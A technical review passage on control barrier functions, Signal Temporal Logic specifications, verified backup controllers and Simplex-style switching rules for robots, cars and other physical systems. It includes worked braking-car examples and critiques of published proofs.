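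Later work has restored disjunction. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (Wiltz and Dimarogonas, 2022) allows the barrier to have kinks where the better alternative changes. *Control Barrier Functions for Disjunctions of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Charitidou and Dimarogonas, 2023) proposes a differentiable function instead. Buyukkocak and colleagues point out that the nearer alternative is not always better. For example, a point at 5 that must go to either 3 or 7.5 and then to 9 wastes time if it goes to 3, even though 3 is nearer.

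Lindemann and Dimarogonas also exclude nested temporal operators. That rules out the air-to-fuel requirement, in which the output must return to its range within two seconds and then stay there for two more.

### A tube around one demonstration

A single trajectory that satisfies the formula already settles which way to go round the obstacle and which alternative to take. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, build a barrier function around such a demonstration, s(t). If its robustness is ρ, then

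h(x, t) = ρ² − L²·|x − s(t)|²

Here L limits how much the score can change with the trajectory, so if two trajectories are never more than r apart, their scores differ by at most L·r. The function h is non-negative when the machine is within ρ/L of the demonstration's point at that time. The points where h is non-negative form a tube around the demonstration, and any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula.

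The proof that L exists follows the structure of the formula. If a predicate's score is a distance, moving the state by 1 metre changes the score by at most 1 metre, so L = 1. "Not" only changes the sign of the score. The other rules take minimums and maximums, and if several numbers each change by at most r, so do their minimum and maximum. The largest L among the predicates therefore works for the whole formula.

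For the robot with the 10-second deadline, a demonstration that ends exactly at p has ρ = 1 and a tube of radius 1 metre. A demonstration that stops 0.7 metres from p also satisfies the formula, but its tube has a radius of only 0.3 metres, so a carelessly chosen demonstration leaves the controller little room to move.

The printed proof defines the distance between two signals as the smallest gap between them over time, but the bound requires the largest. Two paths that cross once have a smallest gap of zero, yet one can still hit a wall that the other avoids. The paper's worked example uses the largest gap.

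The proof also scores a predicate as minus the distance to the set of states where the predicate holds. That score is zero everywhere inside the set, so every satisfying demonstration would have ρ = 0 and a tube of zero width. Signed distance, which is positive inside the set and grows with the distance to its edge, fixes this and still has L = 1. The obstacle margins in the experiments already work this way.

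Akella and colleagues tested the method in 145 simulations and in 15 runs on the Robotarium, a set of small robots at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. Each run took place in a 3.2-by-2-metre area with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot had to avoid the obstacles and make progress towards a goal in every 10-second period. A simplified model of the robot supplied a new demonstration every 0.25 seconds.

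The barrier value stayed positive in every run and the robot hit nothing, although two of the Robotarium runs ended before it reached the goal. The moving obstacles stopped when they came within 0.2 metres of the robot, which made the task easier. The theorem does not cover these runs, because it assumes that the input can push the state in any direction, and a wheeled robot cannot move sideways. The software also clipped the inputs to the robot's limits after the barrier calculation, which can undo the guarantee. The results are therefore evidence that the method works in practice on this robot, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee.

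If the demonstration never exceeds the speed limit, a robot that chooses its velocity directly can obey the limit anywhere in the tube by copying the demonstration's velocity. This keeps its distance from s(t) constant and h unchanged. A car with limited brakes cannot do this because it cannot match a velocity instantly.

*Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025) computes the tube by optimisation, without a demonstration. The tube is a ball whose centre c(t) and radius r(t) follow smooth curves, and the barrier function is 1 − |x − c(t)|²/r(t)². The optimisation adjusts the curves until sampled trajectories inside the tube satisfy the formula with enough slack to cover the gaps between samples.

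This took between 0.35 and 0.50 seconds on four benchmark tasks, while mixed-integer programming took 6.9 to 84.8 seconds. The method of Lindemann and Dimarogonas took nearly 4 seconds on two of the tasks and could not express the other two, which contain nested operators.

The guarantee has gaps, however. The printed constraints cover only trajectories that keep the same relative position in the tube, such as halfway out on the left. With "eventually", a machine that changes its relative position could miss a target that all of those trajectories reach. The proof also shows that the tube is never empty, but it doesn't show that the machine has an input that keeps it inside. Das and colleagues leave input limits to future work.

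### The score of the predicted backup trajectory

Once the backup controller is fixed, a computer can predict the future trajectory from the present state, apart from the effects of disturbances and model errors. Applying the robustness rules to this trajectory gives a score that is a function of the present state, as a barrier function must be.

Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, develop this for requirements of the form "always f(x) ≥ 0". A computer can't simulate forever, so they also need an *end set*, a usually small set of safe states that the backup is known never to leave. Let x̂(τ) be the predicted state after τ seconds under the backup, and let e be a function that is non-negative exactly on the end set. Then h(x) is the smaller of

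- the minimum of f(x̂(τ)) over τ from 0 to T, and
- e(x̂(T)).

If h(x) ≥ 0, the backup keeps the machine safe for T seconds and brings it to a place where it stays safe afterwards.

For the braking car, f is d − 2 and the backup brakes fully. The gap is smallest when the car stops, after a stopping distance of v²/10. A stationary car stays safe if its gap is at least 2 metres, so the end-set margin is also d − 2. Both parts of the minimum therefore equal the car's earlier barrier function, h = d − 2 − v²/10.

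The horizon T has to be long enough for the car to stop, which takes 4 seconds from 20 m/s. With a horizon of 3 seconds, the prediction ends with the car still moving at 5 m/s, outside the end set, so h is negative even if there is plenty of road left. Too short a horizon makes the region smaller but not unsafe.

The computer checks the predicted trajectory only at intervals, so the lowest value of f may fall between two checks. Rabiee and Hoagg therefore require a margin equal to half the interval, times the fastest rate at which the state can change, times the Lipschitz constant of f. For a car travelling at up to 20 m/s with checks every 0.1 seconds, the margin is about 1 metre. The braking car does not need this margin because its gap is smallest at the end of the trajectory, but a car that swerves past an obstacle might be closest to the obstacle between two checks.

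A safety filter also needs the gradient of h, which is undefined where the exact minimum has kinks. Earlier methods dealt with this by imposing a separate condition for every sampled instant, which takes a lot of computation over a long horizon and may leave no input that satisfies every condition. Rabiee and Hoagg replace the minimum with the smooth minimum, which gives a single condition.

The smooth minimum is lower than the exact minimum, so some margin is lost. For the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s, with a 5-second horizon and a check every half second, the exact minimum is 8, while the smooth minimum is 6.47 with k = 1 and 7.86 with k = 10. Much of the loss occurs because the car is stationary at the end of the prediction, so the same lowest value is counted several times.

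This construction respects input limits because the predicted backup never exceeds them. The smooth version may still have states where no admissible input satisfies the filter's condition. Rabiee and Hoagg therefore calculate how close the condition is to becoming impossible to satisfy, and gradually blend from the filter's output to the backup's as that point nears. They tested this in simulations of an inverted pendulum and a ground robot.

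With several backups, such as one that brakes and one that swerves, the state is recoverable if any of them has a non-negative score. The barrier function is then a smooth approximation of the largest score that never exceeds the true maximum.

A filter must compute how every predicted state would change if the present state were slightly different, but a switching rule can skip this calculation because it uses only the value of h.

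### Deadlines and memory

A backup prediction alone does not make a machine meet a deadline. The optimal controller could indefinitely keep the robot in states from which the backup can reach p within 10 seconds, without ever going to p. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* by shortening the prediction as the deadline approaches. With 4 seconds left, the backup must be able to reach p within 4 seconds, and at the deadline the robot must be at p.

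For the robot in the example, take a backup that drives straight towards p at 2 m/s. If the robot would not yet have reached p at the deadline, its predicted score at that moment is

1 − (|x − p| − 2·(10 − t)) = 21 − 2t − |x − p|

This is the shrinking disc again, but the backup's speed now determines its schedule. At 1.5 m/s, the score at the start is −4 because the robot would end up 4 metres outside the target.

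Zhang and colleagues use a predictive controller as the backup, which solves a planning problem at every step. They simulated a robot that controls its acceleration and has to reach two targets in turn while avoiding an obstacle. It reached the first target after 2.77 seconds, with a deadline of 3 seconds, and the second after 5.76 seconds, with a deadline of 6.

The paper acknowledges that its method needs more computation than either the predictive or the barrier method it is compared with. The filter as printed has no input limit, although the backup does. The filter also checks the obstacle only at the current instant and relies on the predictive controller for the rest of the path. For requirements of the form "always, from second 5 on", the method assumes that the machine already satisfies them at second 5, so nothing steers the machine toward satisfying them by then. A planner that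 must find a solution at every step is also harder to verify than full braking, which weakens the case for using it as a backup.

Requirements with memory can use the same prediction if the state includes a clock. In the air-to-fuel example, let c be the time since the output left its range, and suppose the backup will hold the output in range once it has returned. While the output is out of range, a barrier function is

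h = 2 − c − (time the backup needs to bring the output back)

Suppose the output left its range 1 second ago and the backup corrects 4 percentage points per second. If the output is now 3 points outside the range, the return takes 0.75 seconds and h = 0.25. If it is 5 points outside, the return takes 1.25 seconds and h = −0.25, so the backup would be too late. The clock must keep running until the output has stayed in range for 2 seconds, because a brief return does not satisfy the formula.

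### Choosing a construction

| Construction | Formulas covered | Model needed | Work while running | Input limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking region (Lindemann and Dimarogonas) | "Always", "eventually" and "until", joined by "and"; no "or" or nesting | Dynamics in which the input can push the state in any direction | One small optimisation per step | Assumes there are none |
| Region shrinking at top speed (Buyukkocak and colleagues) | Also "or", some nesting and conflicting tasks | Velocity chosen directly | One small optimisation per step; a new task order for recurring tasks | Built in, as one top speed |
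| Demonstration tube (Akella and colleagues) | All of STL, given a demonstration with positive robustness | As for the shrinking region | One small optimisation per step; new demonstrations if the surroundings change | Applied afterwards, outside the proof |
| Optimised tube (Das and colleagues) | Intended for all of STL | Dynamics linear in the input | One small optimisation per step, after computing the tube | Left to future work |
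| Backup trajectory (Rabiee and Hoagg) | "Always", with no end time | A model that predicts the backup's behaviour, and an end set | A simulation of the backup at every step; gradients too for a filter | Built in through the backup |
| Shortening backup horizon (Zhang and colleagues) | "Always" and "eventually", joined by "and" | A model that predicts the backup's behaviour | A planning problem for each "eventually" task | In the backup, but not in the printed filter |

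For a hand-over, it also matters which controller the number describes. A shrinking region or a tube can show that some input keeps the machine on schedule, but the backup may not choose that input. If the backup simply stops the robot, the robot will avoid collisions, but the disc will keep shrinking until the robot is outside it. A switching rule that uses one of these functions therefore needs a backup that follows the region or the tube. The backup-trajectory score describes the controller that will take over, so it is the most direct choice for requirements such as "always d ≥ 2".

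## Proving the backup controller and finding the states it can save

Predicting the backup's trajectory guarantees that the machine stays safe only if the trajectory ends in a set of states that the machine never leaves under the backup's control. Engineers have to prove that such a set exists. They can also prove in advance that the backup keeps the machine safe from any state in a much larger region, so that the switching rule only has to check whether a state is in that region instead of simulating the backup at every step.

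A set S of states belongs to the recoverable region if it meets two conditions:

- No state in S violates the requirement.
- S is forward invariant under the backup controller, so a machine that starts in S stays there.

For the braking car, the region d − 2 − v²/10 ≥ 0 found earlier meets both conditions. The safe set d ≥ 2 meets only the condition about violations. S doesn't have to be large to meet both conditions. For example, it could contain only the state in which the car is standing still 100 metres from the obstacle.

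Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) note in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers on the Simplex architecture, old and recent, assume a verified backup and a correct switching rule. They attribute this to the difficulty of the proof, which must hold for unlimited time.

### Three methods of proof

*Reachability analysis* tracks a whole set of states at once. Starting from a box of states, a computer calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach under the backup in the next short interval. It repeats this until a new set lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones. At this *fixpoint*, further steps add no new states, so the machine never leaves the union while the backup is running. If the union contains no violating state, it meets both conditions.

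The computer has to store each set as a simple shape, which is usually larger than the true set. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step, and the computer encloses it in an upright box. The box is 41% wider than the square, and the next step starts from the box. After eight steps, the true square has returned to its original position, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. This growth is known as the wrapping effect. A failed proof doesn't show that the backup is unsafe, because the computed set may include a violating state that the machine would never reach, or may never settle into a fixpoint.

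A *sum-of-squares barrier certificate* can verify the backup without following trajectories. Engineers write h as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and require it to be negative at every violating state, non-negative at the starting states, and never decreasing under the backup. If the machine has several modes, switching modes must not make a non-negative h negative. Each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative over a region, which is hard to check directly. But a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive everywhere. Searching for coefficients that allow such a rewriting is a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle well.

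Yang, Islam and colleagues applied this method to two small systems in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. In one system, a pump and a valve must keep the level in a water tank between 0 and 11. The solver took 1.1 seconds to find a region from 0.04 to 10.97, almost the whole safe range. This region combines the results for three modes, so the backup must also start in a mode that suits the current level. At 10, for instance, it must start with the pump off.

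In the other system, a car must stop at a stop sign. The search succeeded only when the backup aimed to stop at least 1.3 units of distance before the sign. Solvers work with rounded numbers and sometimes return wrong certificates. Yang and colleagues therefore used a separate program, Z3, to look for any state that breaks one of the conditions. This check took less than 0.3 seconds in each case.

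*Linear matrix inequalities* are the oldest of the three methods. They apply when the machine follows linear dynamics under its backup controller, dx/dt = Ax, where x is the deviation from a resting state. Engineers look for a symmetric matrix P such that V = xᵀPx is positive everywhere except at rest and decreases along every trajectory. V decreases if AᵀP + PA has only negative eigenvalues. This condition is linear in P, so a solver can find P quickly and make the region V ≤ c as large as possible within the safe set. The barrier certificate is then h = c − xᵀPx.

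The region is always an ellipsoid, which fits badly into a safe set made of separate limits on each variable. The largest ellipse in a rectangle fills 79% of it. With four variables the figure drops to 31%, and with ten to about 0.25%.

| Method | Systems covered | Shape of the region | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability with a fixpoint check | Nonlinear systems with several modes, in principle | Union of many small sets | Cost tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables, and a fixpoint may never appear |
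| Sum-of-squares certificate | Polynomial dynamics, with several modes | Bounded by a polynomial curve or surface | Choosing the solver's settings, and numerical errors |
| Linear matrix inequalities | Linear or linearised systems | Ellipsoid | Misses states outside the ellipsoid, and the proof is only as good as the linear model |

The methods can also work together. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) study a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They first verify an ellipsoid using a condition closely related to the matrix inequality above. They then need reachability analysis only to show that the robot enters this ellipsoid in time without straying too far from the path, which doesn't require a fixpoint. When the proof fails for a block of states, the program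 splits the block and tries the proof on each part.

The method stores a separate region for each range of path curvature, so on a gentle bend the robot doesn't have to meet the limits for a sharp one. If the path ahead includes several curvatures, the robot must be inside the region for each of them. The published argument for this step has a gap because each proof assumes that the curvature stays in one range throughout the recovery. A robot could drift out of the region for the second bend while still rounding the first. In the paper's tests, the robot stayed safe despite injected faults. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

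### The cost of a small region

A proven region that is smaller than the true one is safe, but it makes the system switch to the backup when it doesn't have to. Suppose the engineers can prove only the region d − 2 − v²/5 ≥ 0 for the braking car. This region is valid because full braking never makes the expression fall. But at 20 m/s, the car must switch to the backup 82 metres from the obstacle, when 42 would have been enough. If the optimal controller often drives within those extra 40 metres, the backup will repeatedly override it unnecessarily.

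The smaller region gives some accidental protection. A car that starts braking at 82 metres would stop in time even if its brakes had lost half their force. Enlarging the region removes this margin, so engineers then need to allow explicitly for brake wear and other errors.

### Deadlines as clocks

Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small proven region and enlarge it while the system runs. They translate the STL formula into a *monitor automaton* rather than a barrier function. The automaton is a small state machine that runs alongside the model of the plant.

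One of the paper's test systems has two connected water tanks. If the level in the right-hand tank falls to 0.12 metres, it must rise to at least 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The monitor waits until the level reaches 0.12 metres and then starts a clock. If the level reaches 0.3 metres in time, the monitor goes back to waiting. If the clock runs out first, the monitor enters a bad state that it can never leave.

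The full state consists of the two water levels, the backup's mode, the monitor's position and its clock. On this larger state, the deadline becomes an ordinary safety condition requiring the system never to enter the bad state. As in the air-to-fuel example, whether a state is recoverable depends on the clock.

The translation covers "always φ", "eventually[0,t] φ", "always, if ψ then eventually[0,t] φ", and combinations of these with "and", where φ and ψ must be plain conditions on the state. The air-to-fuel requirement is outside this fragment because its operators are nested. The method also produces only a yes or no for each state, not a number that falls as danger approaches, so on its own it is of little use in a reward function.

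### Enlarging the region during operation

When the optimal controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside the proven region, the system first tries to prove the new state safe. It surrounds the predicted state with a small box and runs reachability analysis from the box under the backup. If all the trajectories enter the proven region or reach a new fixpoint without touching a bad state, the system adds the states they pass through to the region. Both conditions still hold because each added state leads to states where the backup is already known to be safe.

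If this proof fails, the system tries to repair the backup by searching for a *patch*, a finite sequence of actions that leads from the new state back into the known region. It verifies the patch before using it. If the search also fails, the backup takes over.

The worked example has a single quantity x that must always stay between −3 and 8. In each control cycle, x rises by 2 if the plant is in upward mode and falls by 1 if it is in downward mode. The backup controller commands downward mode when x is between 0 and 5 and upward mode when x is 0 or slightly below. Otherwise it leaves the mode unchanged. This is a deliberate flaw, because x will keep rising if the plant is in upward mode when x is 5 or more.

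From starting values between 0 and 1, the backup keeps x between −1 and 2. For example, x can go from 0.5 to −0.5, then to 1.5, and back to 0.5. The initial region is therefore [−1, 2]. The optimal controller wants x to be as high as possible, so it keeps asking to go up:

1. From x = 2 it asks for 4. The backup would order "down" there, and x would go from 4 to 3 to 2, which is inside the region. The region becomes [−1, 4].
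2. From x = 4 it asks for 6. The backup would leave the plant in upward mode, and x would go to 8 and then to 10, which violates the requirement. The repair search finds the patch "down, down", which takes x from 6 to 5 to 4. The region becomes [−1, 6].
3. From x = 6 it asks for 8. Another repair brings x back down to 6, and the region becomes [−1, 8].

The region now reaches the upper limit of the requirement. Its lower end is still −1, although the backup could also save the states down to −3, since it would order "up" there. The optimal controller never goes that low, so the system never attempts a proof for those states. This keeps the number of proofs small, but the region is tailored to one controller. After retraining, the old proofs remain valid, but the new controller may go to states that they don't cover.

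### Water tanks and a racing car

In the water-tank experiment, neither tank may rise above 0.8 metres, and the right-hand tank has the refill deadline described above. Maderbacher and colleagues ran three crude optimal controllers for 500 cycles each:

- One never added water. The backup repeatedly stepped in at the last moment before the deadline became impossible to meet, and the number of new proofs rose and fell with the water level.
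- Another added water at a constant high rate. It soon needed no new proofs, but the backup had to keep closing the valve because the tanks were nearly full.
- The third added water at random. Its region also stopped growing after a while.

The constant-rate result shows that a larger region prevents only unnecessary hand-overs. A controller that keeps pushing against the true limit will still repeatedly lose control to the backup.

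In the other experiment, a simulated car drove around simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. It had to stay on the track and, whenever it touched the outer 10% on either side, leave that strip within 2 time units. The backup steered the car to the centre line, turned it parallel to the road and stopped it. On a desktop computer, the initial region took about 20 minutes to compute. Each extension took less than a second, and a switching check without an extension took about 10 milliseconds. Most proofs came in the first lap. Later laps still needed about 40 each because the car never returned to exactly the same position.

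The size of the box around each new state involves a trade-off. A bigger box covers more ground with one proof, but the proof is more likely to fail, and then the backup takes over. The car drove 7.5 laps, or 15,000 control cycles, with no initial region and with four box sizes:

| Box size | Times the backup took over | Extensions of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
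| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

Using the largest box instead of the smallest reduced the extensions by 73% but more than doubled the interventions. Even with the largest box, the backup took over in fewer than 2% of the cycles.

To test repair, Maderbacher and colleagues replaced the backup with one that could only stop the car, and that covered only states within 1 unit of the centre line with the car pointing along the road. The system built the rest from patches that turn the car to one heading and hold it, then turn to another and hold that. The allowed headings and durations give at most 576 candidates for each state. Ten laps with repair took 4 hours of computation for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so the researchers recommend doing the repairs in a simulator before the system goes into service. If the processor is too slow to make these extensions during operation,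 the system can hand control to the backup and leave the proof for later.

Repair also makes the backup more complicated, and simplicity was the original reason for trusting it. The proofs make up for the lost simplicity as long as the model is right, but the car's model lets speed change instantly, so a car at full speed can stop on the spot. The experiment is good evidence that the method can handle a system of this size, but a region computed with this model would be unsafe for a real car, which needs some distance to stop.

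### Backups with a recovery deadline

The approaches so far take a given backup and look for the states it can save. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design the backup together with the region of states it can save. They consider a system that should normally stay in a preferred region inside the safe set. If the system leaves the preferred region, the backup must return it there by a deadline while keeping it in the safe set. With a deadline of 2.5 seconds, the STL specification is "always safe, and if outside the preferred region, then eventually[0, 2.5] inside it".

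The method converts the deadline into a minimum rate of decay for V = xᵀPx. Let r be the distance from the resting state to the nearest edge of the preferred region, R the distance to the farthest point of the safe set, and k the number of control steps before the deadline. At every step, V must fall by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k)

After k steps, the ellipsoid of possible states has shrunk to r/R of its original width in every direction, so it fits inside the preferred region. For example, if r = 0.14 and R = 0.5, a deadline of 2.5 seconds and a step of 20 milliseconds give k = 125, and V must fall by about 2% per step. With a deadline of 1 second, V must fall by about 5% per step.

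A solver then looks for a feedback gain and the largest ellipsoid inside the safe set that achieve this decay. The condition contains the product of the gain and the matrix P, but a change of variables turns it into a linear matrix inequality. Adhikary and Dey report that solving takes about 0.43 seconds on a laptop-class processor, compared with 0.85 seconds for a method based on quadratic programming.

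They repeat the design for several execution rates. A controller that runs every 300 milliseconds uses much less processor time than one that runs every 20, which matters when many programs share one computer. The benchmarks were the pitch control of an aircraft and an inverted pendulum on a cart, each with four state variables:

| System | Recovery deadline | Control periods for which a backup exists |
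|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 s | Five, from 20 to 120 ms |
| Aircraft | 2.5 s | Nine, from 20 to 300 ms |
| Pendulum | 1 s | Regions too small to use |
| Pendulum | 2 s | Three, from 20 to 60 ms |
| Pendulum | 2.5 s | Eight, from 20 to 240 ms |

In the pendulum example, a short deadline shrinks the region. The cart has to return from as far as 0.5 metres to within 0.14 metres of its target, without exceeding 0.5 m/s. To do this in 1 second, it would have to average 0.36 m/s while also balancing the pendulum, which leaves little margin below the speed limit.

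Several backups together cover more states than one. In a pendulum simulation, the starting state was outside the ellipsoid of a faster backup but inside that of the slower, 160-millisecond one. The slower backup brought the pendulum closer to its target, and the faster one then took over. In an aircraft simulation, the available processor time dropped sharply partway through the recovery. The system switched from a period of 240 milliseconds to 300 and later to 60, and the aircraft returned to its preferred region within 2.5 seconds.

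Switching between these backups is safe in the model, because each one takes over only inside its own ellipsoid. The argument that switching also preserves the deadline is weaker, because it adds up decreases in different functions V, and one V can decrease while another increases. The recovery guarantee is stated for every state in the safe set but holds only for those inside at least one of the ellipsoids. With four variables, no single ellipsoid can fill more than 31% of a box-shaped safe set. The printed conditions put no limit on the input, so a real motor might be too weak to carry out the recovery. All the results come from simulations, and Adhikary and Dey leave nonlinear systems and physical tests to future work.

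### Separating the approach from the proof

Methods that predict the backup's trajectory usually use one controller to bring the machine to the end set and keep it there. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two. An *expanding controller* brings the machine to the end set, where the verified backup takes over. The expanding controller needs no separate proof, because predicting its trajectory shows whether it reaches the end set safely.

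Suppose engineers have verified a gentle brake of 2 m/s², but only for speeds up to 5 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop using only the gentle brake, but about 44 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s² until it slows to 5 m/s and then uses the gentle brake. The second approach has a much larger recoverable region, even though the verified part is the same.

Van Wijk and colleagues first tested the idea on a point that must stay between two limits and can accelerate by at most 1 unit in either direction. Inside the end set, the proof requires the backup to stay below its input limit, which restricts how strongly it can react. An expanding controller with 30 times the gain gave a clearly larger region. They also simulated a small quadrotor landing between two walls. With the backup alone, it stopped well short of the goal, and with a separate expanding controller, it got much closer.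 It reached the goal only when the system also adjusted the expanding controller's gains during the flight. All three versions avoided the walls and respected the limits on thrust and turning force. A badly chosen expanding controller may add nothing to the end set, but it doesn't make the system unsafe.

Another way to let the backup controller save more states is to enlarge the end set. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, search offline for a larger set and a polynomial controller that steers every state in it into the original end set within a fixed time. The larger set then serves as the new end set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the end set during operation, using pieces of backup trajectories.

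The search by Chun and colleagues involves products of unknown polynomials, so it is no longer convex. They alternate between two easier problems and generally reach only a local optimum, so a larger set may exist. In their simulations, the optimal controller kept control longer before the safety filter intervened, though only slightly longer for a quadrotor model with four variables. They leave systems with more variables to future work.

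## Deciding when to hand over and when to hand back

Each command from the computer usually stays in force for a whole *control period*, such as a tenth of a second. The switching rule therefore has to check where a command will leave the machine at the end of the period, the next chance to intervene. If the machine is still in the recoverable region then, the backup can take over.

### Why a violation report comes too late

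A runtime monitor compares the signal so far with a formula and reports "satisfied", "violated" or "inconclusive". *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) explains why waiting for a "violated" verdict before handing over can fail. The monitor gives that verdict only when no continuation of the signal could satisfy the formula. It doesn't account for momentum or weak brakes, so a violation can already be unavoidable while the verdict is still "inconclusive".

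At 40 metres and 20 m/s, where h = −2, the braking car can no longer keep a gap of at least 2 metres. Even if it brakes fully from there, the gap falls below 2 metres after 3.1 seconds, with the car still moving at 4.5 m/s. A monitor for "always d ≥ 2" reports the violation only then.

Simulating the optimal controller a short way ahead does not solve the problem either. If the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², a one-second simulation first predicts a violation when the car is 25 metres away. By then it is travelling at 22 m/s and needs 50 metres to stop. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a general counterexample in which one action leads to a state from which both controllers end in a violation, and the path to that violation can be longer than any fixed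 lookahead.

Abate and colleagues instead check for a way back to the region where the backup is known to work. At every step, their system does the following:

1. It asks the optimal controller for the commands it intends to give next, and simulates them.
2. If the simulated machine reaches the backup's region without breaking the formula, the system applies the first command and stores the rest.
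3. If it does not, the system carries out the commands stored at the previous step, which lead back to the region, and the backup then takes over.

The machine always has a checked route back, so it may leave the backup's region for a while. This is useful when stopping is the wrong response. In the paper's case study, a person drove a one-tenth-scale racing car past a marker 2.54 metres from the start, and the car had to pass it at more than 2 m/s. The backup brakes to a halt before the marker, which works only while the car is slow and far enough away. One metre from the start, braking works up to about 1 m/s. Above that speed, the car would pass the marker too slowly if it braked, so it has to speed up.

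The driver first proposed commands that would get the car past the marker fast enough, and the system let it leave the braking region. When the driver later proposed commands that might have left it too slow, the system carried out the stored ones and the car passed in time. (The printed formula also requires the car to reach the marker eventually, which a car that stops short never does. The experiment evidently uses a weaker rule that allows stopping.)

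Abate and colleagues delayed the driver's commands by 250 milliseconds so that there was always a short sequence of commands to check. A predictive controller already plans several steps ahead, but a neural network that outputs one command at a time does not, so the system needs a rule for checking a single command.

### Predicting the barrier value one period ahead

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive such a rule from the barrier certificate that proves the backup safe. Let η be the control period and u the command that the optimal controller proposes. A Taylor expansion estimates the value of h at the end of the period:

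ĥ = h + η·(dh/dt) + (η²/2)·(d²h/dt²) + … + (ηⁿ/n!)·(dⁿh/dtⁿ)

The derivatives are calculated for the proposed command. Stopping after n terms leaves an error of at most

λ = (ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)!) · (largest size of the next derivative)

where "largest" means over all *admissible* states. These are the states in which every variable lies between fixed lower and upper limits. Since λ is valid only while the machine stays within the limits, the rule moves each limit inwards by the furthest that variable can travel in one period. The backup takes over if either

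- ĥ − λ ≤ 0, or
- the state is outside the tightened limits.

The safety proof is by induction. If neither condition holds, the machine cannot leave the admissible states during the period, so λ is a valid bound. The true value of h at the end of the period is at least ĥ − λ, which is positive, so the backup can still keep the machine safe from there. If either condition holds, the backup takes over immediately, from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. A machine that starts in the recoverable region therefore stays safe.

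The printed proof has a small gap. It uses ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout the period, although ĥ estimates h at the end of the period. In principle, h could dip below zero and recover before the next check. Using the lowest value of the Taylor polynomial over the period would close the gap.

The rule takes little computation while the machine is running because the formula it evaluates is prepared in advance. The earlier design by Yang, Islam and colleagues had to calculate a set of reachable states at every decision.

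### The braking car, step by step

Suppose the car's control period is 0.1 seconds and its optimal controller commands a constant acceleration of 2 m/s². With h = d − 2 − v²/10, this command gives dh/dt = −v − (v/5)·2 = −1.4v. At 20 m/s, h falls at 28 metres per second, so a first-order estimate takes it from its current value of 8 to 8 − 2.8 = 5.2 at the end of the period. The second derivative is −2.8 at every speed, which gives λ = 2.8 × 0.1²/2 = 0.014. The guaranteed value is therefore 5.2 − 0.014 = 5.186.

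| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | h now | h after another period of acceleration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50.00 | 20.0 | 8.00 | 5.19 | Accept |
| 0.1 | 47.99 | 20.2 | 5.19 | 2.34 | Accept |
| 0.2 | 45.96 | 20.4 | 2.34 | −0.53 | Hand over |

The rule rejects the third command even though the car is 46 metres from the obstacle and h is still positive. Full braking holds h at 2.34, so if the backup keeps control, the car stops 4.3 metres from the obstacle.

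That is 2.3 metres more than required. The rule could not use this margin because another period of acceleration would have reduced it by 2.9 metres. With a period of 0.01 seconds, each period of acceleration would reduce the margin by less than 0.3 metres, and the car would stop within 0.3 metres of the limit.

A fixed threshold on h would be simpler, but it would have to allow for the worst possible command. Catching this acceleration would require a threshold of at least 2.9, which would also reject gentle braking at 3 m/s² from the last state in the table. The predictive rule accepts that braking, which would leave h at about 1.5.

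However, the tightened limits can be stricter than necessary. If the admissible states include speeds up to 30 m/s, the gap could shrink by 3 metres in one period. With a lower limit of 0 on the gap, the rule then hands over whenever the gap is less than 3 metres, even if the car is moving at only 1 m/s. This happens because the rule uses the largest movement possible from any admissible state, including states far from the present one.

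### Handing control back

The backup is usually slower or less efficient, so designers want the optimal controller to regain control once the danger has passed. Damare and colleagues hand control back when

h ≥ m·η·|dh/dt|

and the state is inside limits tightened by m periods of movement, where m is a whole number greater than 1. If h kept changing at its present rate, it would stay non-negative for at least m more periods. The hand-back threshold is stricter than the hand-over threshold, and this difference, known as *hysteresis*, keeps the system from switching straight back to the backup.

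The paper describes this rule as a heuristic that does not affect safety. That is true only if the hand-over check also covers the first command after the hand-back, and the printed switching logic omits the check at that step. The rule's behaviour also depends on which controller's dh/dt it uses. In the car example, h does not change under full braking, so the condition is met immediately if the rule uses the backup's dh/dt. After one period of braking, the car would be travelling at 19.9 m/s with h = 2.34. Handing back without a check would let it accelerate again, and h would fall to −0.46.

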